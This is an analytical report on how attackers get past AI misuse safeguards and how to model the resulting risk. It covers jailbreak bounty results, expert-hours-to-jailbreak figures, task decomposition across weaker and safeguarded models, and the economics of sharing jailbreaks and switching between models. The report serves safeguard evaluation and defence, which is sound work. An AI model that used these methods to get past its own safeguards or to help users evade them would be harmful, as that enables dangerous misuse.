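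Filter changes could matter more in a safeguarded arm. Suppose half the participants finish before a developer relaxes a filter, and 8% of them succeed, while the other half start afterwards, and 20% of them succeed. The trial's overall success rate would be 14%, which is not the rate for either version of the product. Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology filter was a change of this kind.

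The remedy in Paskov and colleagues' study is for developers to provide versioned snapshots. Developers would guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label both the model and its configuration, and give researchers secure access. In a trial arm with safeguards, the label would have to cover the filters and the rules for banning users, because changing a filter can increase refusals even if the model's weights stay the same. A snapshot cannot show the effect of patching, but researchers would know which safeguards their participants faced. This depends on developers' cooperation, and only one of the 16 people interviewed for the study worked at an AI company.

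Researchers cannot hold users' skill fixed in the same way. One interviewee expected that repeating a study with the same people six months later would give a different result, because they would know the models better by then. Researchers can test participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance it across the arms or train everyone to a common level. These steps make the arms comparable, but they do not show how people will perform after another year of practice.

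Repeating a trial is also much harder than repeating a benchmark, since each new model needs new participants. The METR essay proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released, unless anyone can download the model's weights. A trial with the filters off could show that the risk had grown, but the developer would need separate evidence of how well its current safeguards hold up. The results would also be somewhat out of date. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the newest model in the trial was already six months old.

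## How attackers probe, learn, share and switch

Most of the evidence on how people adapt to refusals comes from safeguard evaluations, not uplift trials. Attackers adapt in at least four ways, but these evaluations mainly measure one.

### Four forms of adaptation

Probing means trying different inputs on one system and using its responses to choose the next input. The attacker learns about that system, but this knowledge may become useless when the developer retrains a filter.

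Learning means growing more skilled with practice, so that the next system takes less time even if the attacker has never used it before.

Sharing means taking over a method that somebody else found. The attacker skips the search and needs only enough skill to follow the method.

Switching, which criminologists call displacement, means moving to another target, tool or method after being blocked. A user blocked by one AI model might try another model, a search engine or a human expert, or divide the task differently. Switching can defeat a safeguard's purpose even if nobody breaks the safeguard itself.

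Probing, learning, sharing and switching can all produce the same result in a trial. A participant who fails on Monday and succeeds on Friday may have found a gap by trial and error, become better at finding gaps, read about one on a forum, or got the answer from another model. Each calls for a different response. Retraining a filter makes attackers' knowledge of the old one obsolete but leaves their skill intact. Account bans make probing harder but hardly affect someone whose borrowed method works the first time. Improving one model does not stop people from using another.

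| Form | Data that would reveal it | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Time-stamped logs of every attempt and response on one system | Luck, if someone repeats one request until it works |
| Learning | Time to first success on several unfamiliar systems, in random order | Later systems that happen to be easier |
| Sharing | Near-identical inputs from unconnected accounts, and interviews about where methods came from | Several people finding the same obvious method |
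| Switching | Logs of every tool a participant uses, not just the assigned model | Giving up |

Learning is the hardest to isolate. Suppose two filters each take beginners ten hours on average, and researchers choose at random which one each participant faces first. If whichever filter comes second takes six hours, practice has saved four hours. If it still takes ten, what people learned on the first filter didn't help them with the second. The researchers would also have to count participants who never succeeded, because if they averaged only the successful times, they could mistake weaker participants dropping out for an improvement in skill.

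### Thousands of hours against one set of filters

The largest published record of probing comes from Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs, and are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer ten harmful questions.

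Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers, and nine contained more than six, even though an answer counted if it had only half the detail that an unsafeguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail and combined each participant's reports, the most successful participant had six answers.

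Some conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Participants received a description of the system, and for most of the programme they learned which of their answers had passed and could then submit once more. Other conditions made the task harder or gave participants less reason to continue. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product, and participants had no financial reason to improve an answer that had already reached half detail.

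Requiring answers to all ten questions also hides large differences between them. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. The filters were therefore much weaker against someone who needed one particular answer than the absence of a universal jailbreak suggests.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four people got through all eight levels. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

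If the four successes had been equally likely to come at any time in the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been only 0.7% ((2/7)⁴). The chance of success therefore probably rose during the week, for several possible reasons. People needed time to work through eight levels, and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. Participants may also have become more skilled or exchanged ideas. The published totals cannot separate these explanations, but a timed record of each person's attempts might.

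An automatic grader told participants in the demonstration whether each answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and harder. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. The demonstration therefore shows what probing can achieve when feedback is fast and the filters don't change.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the same kind of test on four later systems. It counts serious flaws, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions.

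| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Attempts per flaw | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None |

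The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on a single flaw. If the production version had been no better than the separate filters, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been no better than the two-stage version, the chance of finding one or none would have been 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the evidence of improvement is even weaker.

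The result also depends on who searches for jailbreaks. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The time a successful person took is a poor estimate of the effort an attack requires. The one serious flaw in the production version took its finder 30 hours, but participants as a group spent about 1,736 hours to produce it. A participant of average ability should expect to spend far more than 30 hours. The 30-hour figure describes the fastest known attacker, who may matter more than the average one if willing to share the attack.

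A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two known attacks. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore have to keep probing after the first success to find a method that does less damage to the answers. This protection may not last, since newer research has found that more capable models lose little ability when jailbroken.

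### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, the earlier system took ten minutes of expert time and the later one more than seven hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

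The two figures measure different forms of adaptation. The expert got past the first system in ten minutes by finding and applying a flaw that was already public, but took seven hours on the second because it required a new method. Part of the 40-fold increase is therefore the extra time needed to invent a method. Once somebody publishes that method, the second system might also take ten minutes, until its developer patches it.

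Protection varies within a single model too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says experts took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI explains that companies build some filters for only one category of misuse. An expert-hours figure should therefore always come with the category it refers to.

In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier version. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

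By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 calls the model's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Attackers also have better tools. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the probing, expert hours understate the work, and an attacker's computing budget may matter more than their patience.

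AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Its figures for experts are therefore a reasonable minimum for novices who work alone, but not for novices who can copy an expert's attack.

### Uneven protection and the value of experience

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports July 2026 results from the research organisation FAR.AI. A random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target, and the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

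That exclusion matters most for the two models that resisted attack. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successful attacks were adaptive.

FAR.AI's tests also give a rare indication of how much experience helps an attacker. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Neither set worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so this person's experience gave no measurable advantage against the strongest safeguards.

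This comparison involves only one expert, and it shows the value of accumulated experience but not how quickly a beginner could acquire it. An uplift trial that lasts days or weeks loses little by ignoring learning if expertise takes years to develop, but it could seriously underestimate what its participants would later achieve if a few weeks of practice are enough. None of these evaluations tracked how individuals improved from one system to the next.

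### How sharing changes the cost

Sharing spreads the cost of finding a universal jailbreak over everyone who uses it. Let S be the time needed to find it, u the time each person needs to use it, and m the number of people who use it before it stops working. The average time per person is:

- without sharing: S + u
- with sharing: S / m + u

Suppose a jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and one hour to use. An attacker working alone spends 31 hours. If that attacker shares it with 99 others, they each spend one hour, and the average across all 100 is 1.3 hours. A safeguard that would have discouraged nearly all of them now discourages only those who would not spend an hour. The same arithmetic applies to one person with many requests, who can reuse a universal jailbreak instead of searching for a new one each time.

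When a jailbreak works on only one question, the effort of finding it is spread over far fewer uses. To get answers to ten questions, attackers would need to find and share ten such jailbreaks. This is why developers put so much effort into preventing universal jailbreaks, even though a narrow one can also release dangerous information.

Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks separately rates how easily an attacker can obtain a jailbreak and how easily they can then turn it into an attack. It also rates how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for ease of access, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, gets zero. Posting a jailbreak online can therefore raise its severity even though the model has not changed.

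Bounties discourage people from sharing a method by paying them to report it privately. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first Constitutional Classifiers programme and $55,000 to the winners of the demonstration. It now invites researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Bounties work best on people who want money or recognition from the developer. They offer little to someone who wants to use the jailbreak, and some people may prefer the attention that a public claim can bring. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

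Patching reduces m. If the developer patches the method after three people have used it, the average time per attacker in the example rises from 1.3 hours to 11, and the next attacker must find a new method. Bounties and patching depend on each other, because a developer can patch only the methods it knows about, and a report is of little use if nobody acts on it.

A patch may block the exact wording of a jailbreak without blocking the method behind it. Timm and colleagues adapted published methods because they expected developers to have blocked exact copies. Adapting a method takes more effort than copying one that works, but probably less than inventing one. Developers therefore need to block variations too, at the risk of refusing more harmless requests.

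OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, to see whether they still worked, and against new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To the extent that the set consists of known attacks, the difference measures how much less effective those attacks have become, but not how long attackers would need to find a new one that works.

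A developer's safeguards no longer help once people can download a model's weights. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off its filters, and that the developer cannot patch copies it does not host.

### Combining models

An attacker who switches models can keep using the first one. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt warned in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people could combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not, and get results that neither model would produce alone. Evaluators who test each model separately would miss this risk.

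Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turned the concern into an automated test. A weaker model with few safeguards takes the attacker's place. It divides a harmful task into smaller requests, puts them to a stronger, safeguarded model, and combines the answers. The uplift is the difference between two success rates:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

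Here T is a set of tasks, r_attack is the share completed by attacking the stronger model, and r_weak is the share the weaker model completes alone. This measure has the same form as uplift in a human trial, with the weaker model as the control arm.

The test uses 50 multiple-choice biology questions and allows 12 calls to the stronger model per question. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the seven target models.

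| Safeguarded model | Direct question | Best ordinary jailbreak | Best result from dividing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Dividing the task gave the attacker the greatest advantage on GPT-5, the model that best resisted ordinary jailbreaks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker would have done better with a jailbreak. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated the strength of its safeguards against an attacker who could switch methods.

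The size of the uplift is less certain. Brown and colleagues started with 4,800 candidate questions and dropped those the weaker models could usually answer, so r_weak is low by design. On a typical set of tasks, the weaker model would do better alone and the uplift would probably be smaller. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points as an estimate of performance on similar questions. The answer key comes from agreement among several strong models, which could all be wrong.

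As a countermeasure, Brown and colleagues propose judging a user's requests together over time and blocking the user when the combined evidence suggests misuse. This requires a stable account or identity, so attackers may try to avoid it by changing accounts. Developers have begun to work in this direction, and OpenAI lists better handling of context across conversations among its improvements for Astra.

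### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

Using a weaker model as the attacker has practical advantages over recruiting people. Researchers can run it thousands of times at little cost, and they can reset it so that the same attacker faces two safeguards without learning anything from the first. A human trial can make this comparison only between different groups of people. Using a model also means that nobody has to spend weeks practising how to get dangerous information.

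Researchers can also use a model to study learning under controlled conditions. When Brown and colleagues trained the weaker model to divide tasks better, its score with GPT-5 rose from 45% to 51%, although it still lacked the knowledge to answer the questions itself. The rise is small compared with the margin of error, but the same design could measure how performance changes with each round of practice.

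However, the researchers set the model's limit at 12 calls, and a model doesn't get discouraged, worry about the police or lose interest, so the test cannot show how many people would stop after two. Researchers would also have to supply any new method that a person might hear about from a friend. The model's abilities differ from a novice's too. It may have more knowledge of biology but be worse at recognizing an answer that makes no sense.

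A model standing in for human attackers is therefore more useful for estimating what a given amount of adaptation could achieve than how much people would adapt. It also cannot carry out laboratory work, where an answer that looks correct may fail in practice. Researchers could test whether models are adequate substitutes by giving people and models the same tasks and safeguards. If the safeguards ranked in the same order for both groups, developers could use models to screen many designs and run human trials only on the most promising ones.

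### Do blocked attackers simply move on?

Some people argue that safeguards on one model achieve little because a determined attacker will use another. Timm and colleagues suggest that blocked attackers could "shop around", and they measured cost differences that might make this worthwhile. Those differences show that a cheaper target exists, but not how many people would find it and switch. None of the safeguard tests above followed blocked attackers to other models. The best evidence on switching comes from research on terrorism and crime.

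American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Hijackings fell sharply after the detectors arrived, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased, and so did assassinations. Terrorists seem to have switched from hijacking to attacks that the detectors did not make harder.

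This study supports the claim that attackers switch to other kinds of attack, but it doesn't show that the detectors were useless. Whether the increase in other attacks cancelled out the fall in hijackings depends on how much harm each kind of attack does. The detectors may also have caused only part of that fall, since the United States and Cuba signed an agreement on hijackers in February 1973.

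Research on ordinary crime finds less displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. These evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for instance to another place, time or target. Crime had moved in 26% of them. In another 27%, crime also fell beyond the measure's direct reach. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare them, the gains were usually larger than the amount of crime that moved elsewhere.

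The 26% is the share of observations with some displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. It may be too low, because evaluators can miss crime that moves somewhere they are not looking. Even so, the review is strong evidence that blocking one opportunity does not always send the same amount of crime elsewhere.

The most likely reason the findings differ is that the offenders differ. Terrorist groups have a lasting goal, an organisation and several ways to attack. Many ordinary offenders take an easy opportunity and do not look for another if it is blocked. People who misuse AI models probably include both types. Someone who asks a dangerous question out of anger or curiosity may drop the idea after a refusal, while a group that has planned an attack for months is likely to try other models. The most dangerous attackers are therefore probably the most likely to switch, which makes the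 crime figures too optimistic for catastrophic risks.

Even complete displacement can leave a benefit if the alternative is worse. Suppose a safeguard blocks people who would otherwise have succeeded. Let d be the share who switch, and r the chance that a switcher succeeds by another route. Then:

share of attacks prevented = 1 − d × r

If 60% of attackers switch methods and half of those succeed, the safeguard prevents 70% of the attacks. If everyone switches and half succeed, it still prevents 50%. It prevents nothing only if everyone switches and succeeds. The formula counts all attacks equally, so it would overstate the benefit if people switched to a more harmful method, as some terrorists may have done after 1973.

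The value of r depends on the best alternative that attackers can find and use, which no single developer can control. Downloadable models set a minimum for how capable that alternative is. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A blocked attacker who switched to a downloadable model would therefore lose several months of progress in cyber capability. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time that strong safeguards can give governments and companies to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The buffer is longest for abilities that only the newest models have, and it shrinks as downloadable models catch up.

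## A model that turns the cost of evading safeguards into risk

Clymer and colleagues built an "uplift model" that estimates harm from the results of a safeguard evaluation. The model is part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer has to show that its AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount to the yearly risk from one threat, novices who try to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

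A developer doesn't need a risk model if getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, because the assistant then doesn't help a sensible attacker. Clymer and colleagues offer their model for less clear-cut cases. Its central idea is that safeguards use up attackers' time, and attackers who run out of time or patience never finish.

### The inputs

Most of the inputs are expert judgements, some informed by tests of what the assistant can do. Only E(r) comes from attacks on the safeguards.

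| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| T | Time an attacker will invest in an attempt, which varies between people | Experts on the threat |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, which describes how common each length of time is | Experts on the threat |
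| p_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t with no assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the assistant and no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| r | Number of harmful requests answered so far | A running count |
| E(r) | Total time spent on evasion to get r requests answered | Safeguard evaluation |
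| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with safeguards on | The model calculates it |

The evasion cost curve, E(r), starts at zero and rises as the attacker gets more answers. It rises steadily if a safeguard forces attackers to start again with every request, but a universal jailbreak makes it jump once and then stay nearly flat.

### How safeguards slow the attacker down

The model's main equation links the two success curves:

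p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker takes time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. Under the equation, both attackers have the same chance of success once they have the same number of answers.

Suppose a novice makes 10 requests a week but must spend an extra week evading safeguards for every 10 answers. After four weeks, the novice has 20 answers. Someone with an unsafeguarded assistant would have 20 after two weeks, so the probability of success is the same at those two points: p_post(4) = p_pre(2). The safeguards stretch the success curve over time but don't lower the probability it eventually reaches.

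### From success curves to risk

Yearly risk with the safeguarded assistant is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral runs over all lengths of time from zero upwards. It gives the average chance of success across attackers, some of whom stop early and some of whom keep going for months. Multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives expected damage per year. The uplift is the difference between this risk and the risk with no assistant:

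U = R_post − R_none

R_none should have the same form, with p_none in place of p_post. But Clymer and colleagues' printed formula uses p_pre, the curve for the assistant without safeguards. This looks like a misprint, since they define p_none for this purpose and p_none fits the accompanying text. Using the printed formula would mean subtracting the risk from the assistant without safeguards. Because safeguards in this model can only slow an attacker down, the uplift would then always be zero or less, and every assistant would appear safe.

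### An invented example

The figures here are invented. An attack needs 40 requests, and a novice makes 10 a week. The time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 weeks, so the share willing to spend at least t weeks is e^(−t/6). Attackers who get all 40 answers succeed 10% of the time, and those who stop earlier never succeed.

| Safeguards | Evasion time | Total time | Share who persist long enough |
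|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 weeks | 51% |
| A week of evasion per 10 requests | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 26% |
| One jailbreak that takes 2 weeks to find | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 37% |
| The same jailbreak, learned from someone else | 0.1 week | 4.1 weeks | 50% |

The last two rows describe the same safeguard. It looks fairly effective if each attacker has to find a jailbreak independently, but almost useless if attackers can copy one.

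Suppose the same work takes 20 weeks without an assistant. 3.6% of attackers would persist that long, so 1,000 attempts would produce 3.6 successes. With the safeguards in the second row, the same number of attempts would produce 26.4 successes, an uplift of 22.8. The misprinted formula would subtract 51.3 successes instead of 3.6, giving an uplift of about −25.

A developer should also avoid replacing E(r) with its average. Suppose half of all attackers get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need 8 weeks. The average is 4 weeks, as in the second row, but 51% of the first group and 14% of the second would persist, or 32% overall. Using the average would give 26% and hide the attackers who find evasion easy.

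### Where attackers would change their behaviour

Clymer and colleagues list their assumptions and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make each assumption conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. To do this, the developer has to know whether an error in each assumption would overstate or understate the risk. The Lucas critique applies wherever the model holds something fixed that attackers would change in response to the safeguards.

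| Assumption | How attackers might respond | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | A helpful assistant attracts more people, or strict safeguards put some off | Too low if it attracts people, too high if they are put off |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as without safeguards | They skip the requests that are hardest to get answered, or take them elsewhere | Too low |
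| Attempts are independent | They share methods | Too low |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day | They collect answers quickly before a patch | Too low |
| The distribution of T is the same with and without safeguards (implied by the equations) | Refusals discourage them, or partial success encourages them | Too high if discouraged, too low if encouraged |
| A new jailbreak does not change the number of attempts | News of it attracts more people | Too low |

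Most of these errors make the risk look smaller than it is, but other parts of the procedure tend to make it look larger. For example, red-teamers may choose the easiest requests first, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of error cancel out.

### How many people try

Risk is proportional to the number of attempts, a, but the equations use the same a with and without the assistant. If the safeguarded assistant in the example doubled the number of attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, successes would rise from 26.4 to 52.7, and the uplift would rise from 22.8 to 49.1.

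Later models break down the number of attempts further but still don't fully explain it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes per year. Both can change when AI becomes available. They acknowledge that more people would probably try if success became more likely, but leave this effect out of their calculations.

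Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They define volume uplift as

(attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) / (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

The number of attacks generally rose with AI, most of all in scenarios with less skilled attackers. No single factor (attackers, attempts, chance of success or damage) explained most of the added risk across all nine scenarios, so a model that varies only the chance of success would miss much of that risk. These results are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in one scenario, and language models acting as experts supplied the estimates for the other eight. The human experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and attempts than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise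 against using their exact figures for decisions.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does let AI change how many people attempt an attack. The report estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker or very small group causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% if AI gives strong help with both laboratory work and planning. In this scenario, Righetti assumes that the share of people who would try in a given year doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 per million among capable science and engineering graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 per million among other capable people, but stays at 0.3 per million among laboratory biologists with doctorates.

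A rough calculation from Righetti's central values suggests that holding these shares fixed would lower the estimate for the AI scenario by 40% to 50%. The number of capable people would still grow about elevenfold, so the number of attempts would rise even if nobody became more willing to try. Clymer and colleagues hold *a* fixed, which leaves out both effects. But Righetti's doubling is a judgement, and the 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%. The scenario also assumes no safeguards, so it can't show what they would prevent.

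The objection to fixed attempt counts is older than these models. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed a computer model that the Department of Homeland Security had used to assess bioterrorism. In that model, experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions, much as they might for floods. The committee objected that terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans. It recommended calculating an adversary's choices from their goals and the defences they face, such as with a model where the defender invests first and the attacker then responds.

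That approach would answer the Lucas critique in principle, but it needs information about attackers' goals that a developer may not have. The same committee also criticised the government's model for being more detailed than the data could support. A fixed value of a is therefore a reasonable first step if the developer repeats the calculation with much higher and lower values, and with values that rise as success becomes more likely.

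### Which requests they make, and to whom

An attacker who faces safeguards can still follow the original plan, so other options cannot hurt someone who chooses well. Suppose the attacker in the second row of the example finds half of the answers elsewhere, which takes an extra half week. Evasion then takes two weeks instead of four, the total falls from 8 weeks to 6.5, and the share who persist rises from 26% to 34%. A confused novice might instead waste time on useless requests, which would make the estimate too high, but a developer could not count on that.

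Attackers can also switch assistants. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. If the two-week jailbreak in the example took a hundredth of that time on an equally capable assistant, 51% of attackers would persist, as many as if the first assistant had no safeguards. The first assistant would then add nothing to the risk, because attackers could do as well without it, but its safeguards would also prevent nothing. To capture this, p_none has to include the other assistants attackers can use.

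*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of downloadable AI systems, treats switching as a race between adversaries finding a substitute for a withheld model and defenders putting a defence in place. In one example, defenders need an average of two years and adversaries three months, so the chance that the defence comes first within a one-year window is about 11%. The paper also distinguishes opportunists from determined adversaries. Safeguards that a skilled user can remove may still be worthwhile if they deter enough opportunists and do not hinder defenders too much. Clymer and colleagues' model could represent the same distinction by giving the two groups different values of T and E(r).

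### What independence does and does not affect

Expected damage does not depend on whether attempts are independent, as long as the estimated chance of success for each attempt is right. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each produce one success on average either way. If they are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65%. If all ten depend on the same jailbreak, there might be a 10% chance that all succeed and a 90% chance that none do. A government preparing for the worst year would care about this difference.

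Sharing methods also changes attackers' chance of success. In the example, it raises the proportion who persist from 37% to 50%. A red team whose members work separately would miss this, so Clymer and colleagues have their red team keep searching the internet for published jailbreaks after release. This corrects for methods that attackers share publicly, but not for those they share privately.

A successful attack could also change later attempts, by inspiring imitators or prompting governments to tighten controls. The National Research Council committee thought that every assumption and parameter in the government's model would change after a first attack. It recommended removing the part of the model that simulated repeated attacks.

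### Time and the pace of requests

The model holds attackers' patience constant when the safeguards change, which is more plausible than assuming a fixed quitting rate. Still, someone who has obtained 35 of 40 answers may decide to continue, and someone who gets nothing in the first week may lose hope. If the mean of T rose from 6 weeks to 8, 37% of attackers would persist through the eight weeks in the second row, and if it fell to 4 weeks, 14% would.

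Clymer and colleagues also assume that a novice gains nothing from more than a certain number of answers per day, which experts in their safety case put at three. This assumption makes frequent patching effective, since an attacker who finds a jailbreak can use it for only a few answers before it stops working. But an attacker who expects a patch has a reason to ask everything at once and save the answers. The assumption is weaker when people can write all their questions in advance than when they must try each answer in a laboratory before they know what to ask next.

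The assistant could also affect risk in ways unrelated to time, for example by leading attackers to a more damaging plan, but Clymer and colleagues assume it doesn't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), however, gives a reason the risk could be lower than expected. It calculates the chance of completing a biological attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, so one difficult physical stage can keep the total low. If advice raised the chance of completing a planning stage from 30% to 90%, but only 1% of people could do the laboratory work, the overall chance of success would rise from just 0.3% to 0.9%. Experts who base p_pre mainly on tests of an assistant's answers could therefore easily set it too high.

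### A universal jailbreak after release

E(r) can fall suddenly once many people have access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by letting novices begin attempts at random times and then removing the effect of all safeguards on a chosen day. Novices keep the progress they have made. If a novice's chance of success has reached p_post(t), the simulation finds the time t′ at which p_pre(t′) equals p_post(t), then continues along the unsafeguarded curve from t′.

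In the invented example, an attacker who must spend a week evading safeguards for every 10 requests has 20 answers after four weeks. If a universal jailbreak appears then, the remaining 20 answers take two weeks instead of four.

Clymer and colleagues average the results of many runs. In their example, risk rises after release and levels off over many months. When the jailbreak appears, risk rises again and crosses the developer's threshold three months later. They compare this lag with the last of the developer's three policies:

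- Before release, the developer evaluates the assistant's capabilities and safeguards, and releases it only if estimated risk is below the threshold.
- After release, the developer keeps testing the safeguards, including with jailbreaks that other people have found.
- If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects this within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

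One month fits comfortably within three and leaves up to two months to discover the jailbreak, because the month starts only when an evaluation finds it.

The three-month lag depends on the chosen inputs, including how far below the threshold the risk was at the start. The invented example gives a quite different result. Suppose for simplicity that 100 attempts begin each week and attackers attack as soon as they have the fortieth answer. Before the jailbreak, about 26 attackers a week reach that point. In the four weeks after it appears, about 300 do, compared with 105 if the safeguards had held. The number then settles at 51 a week. The surge occurs because people at every stage speed up at once. A developer that took a month to respond would act just as the surge ended.

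The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how often people start new attempts. The AI Security Institute, which helped produce the safety case, expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow while a system is in use. If news of the jailbreak doubled the number of new attempts, the weekly figure in the example would settle at about 103 instead of 51.

### When one month is too long

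Clymer and colleagues call one month an arbitrary choice and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They leave such threats as an open problem. Their safety case is also hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers, because evading the safeguards then adds little time in total, even if each answer takes a lot of effort to get.

Some cyberattacks probably belong to this group. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers develop exploits for a software flaw very soon after its disclosure, and advises organisations to measure how long they take to update all their machines. If an attack took three days, one person could carry out ten in a row during a one-month response period.

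A faster assistant can cause the same problem even if the threat doesn't change. Suppose novices in the example could make 40 useful requests a week instead of 10. The work would then take one week. If a jailbreak took two weeks to find, 61% of attackers would persist instead of 37%. Once the jailbreak was public, a new attacker could finish in 1.1 weeks. An AI agent that carried out some of the steps could shorten the work further and invalidate the assumption that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks.

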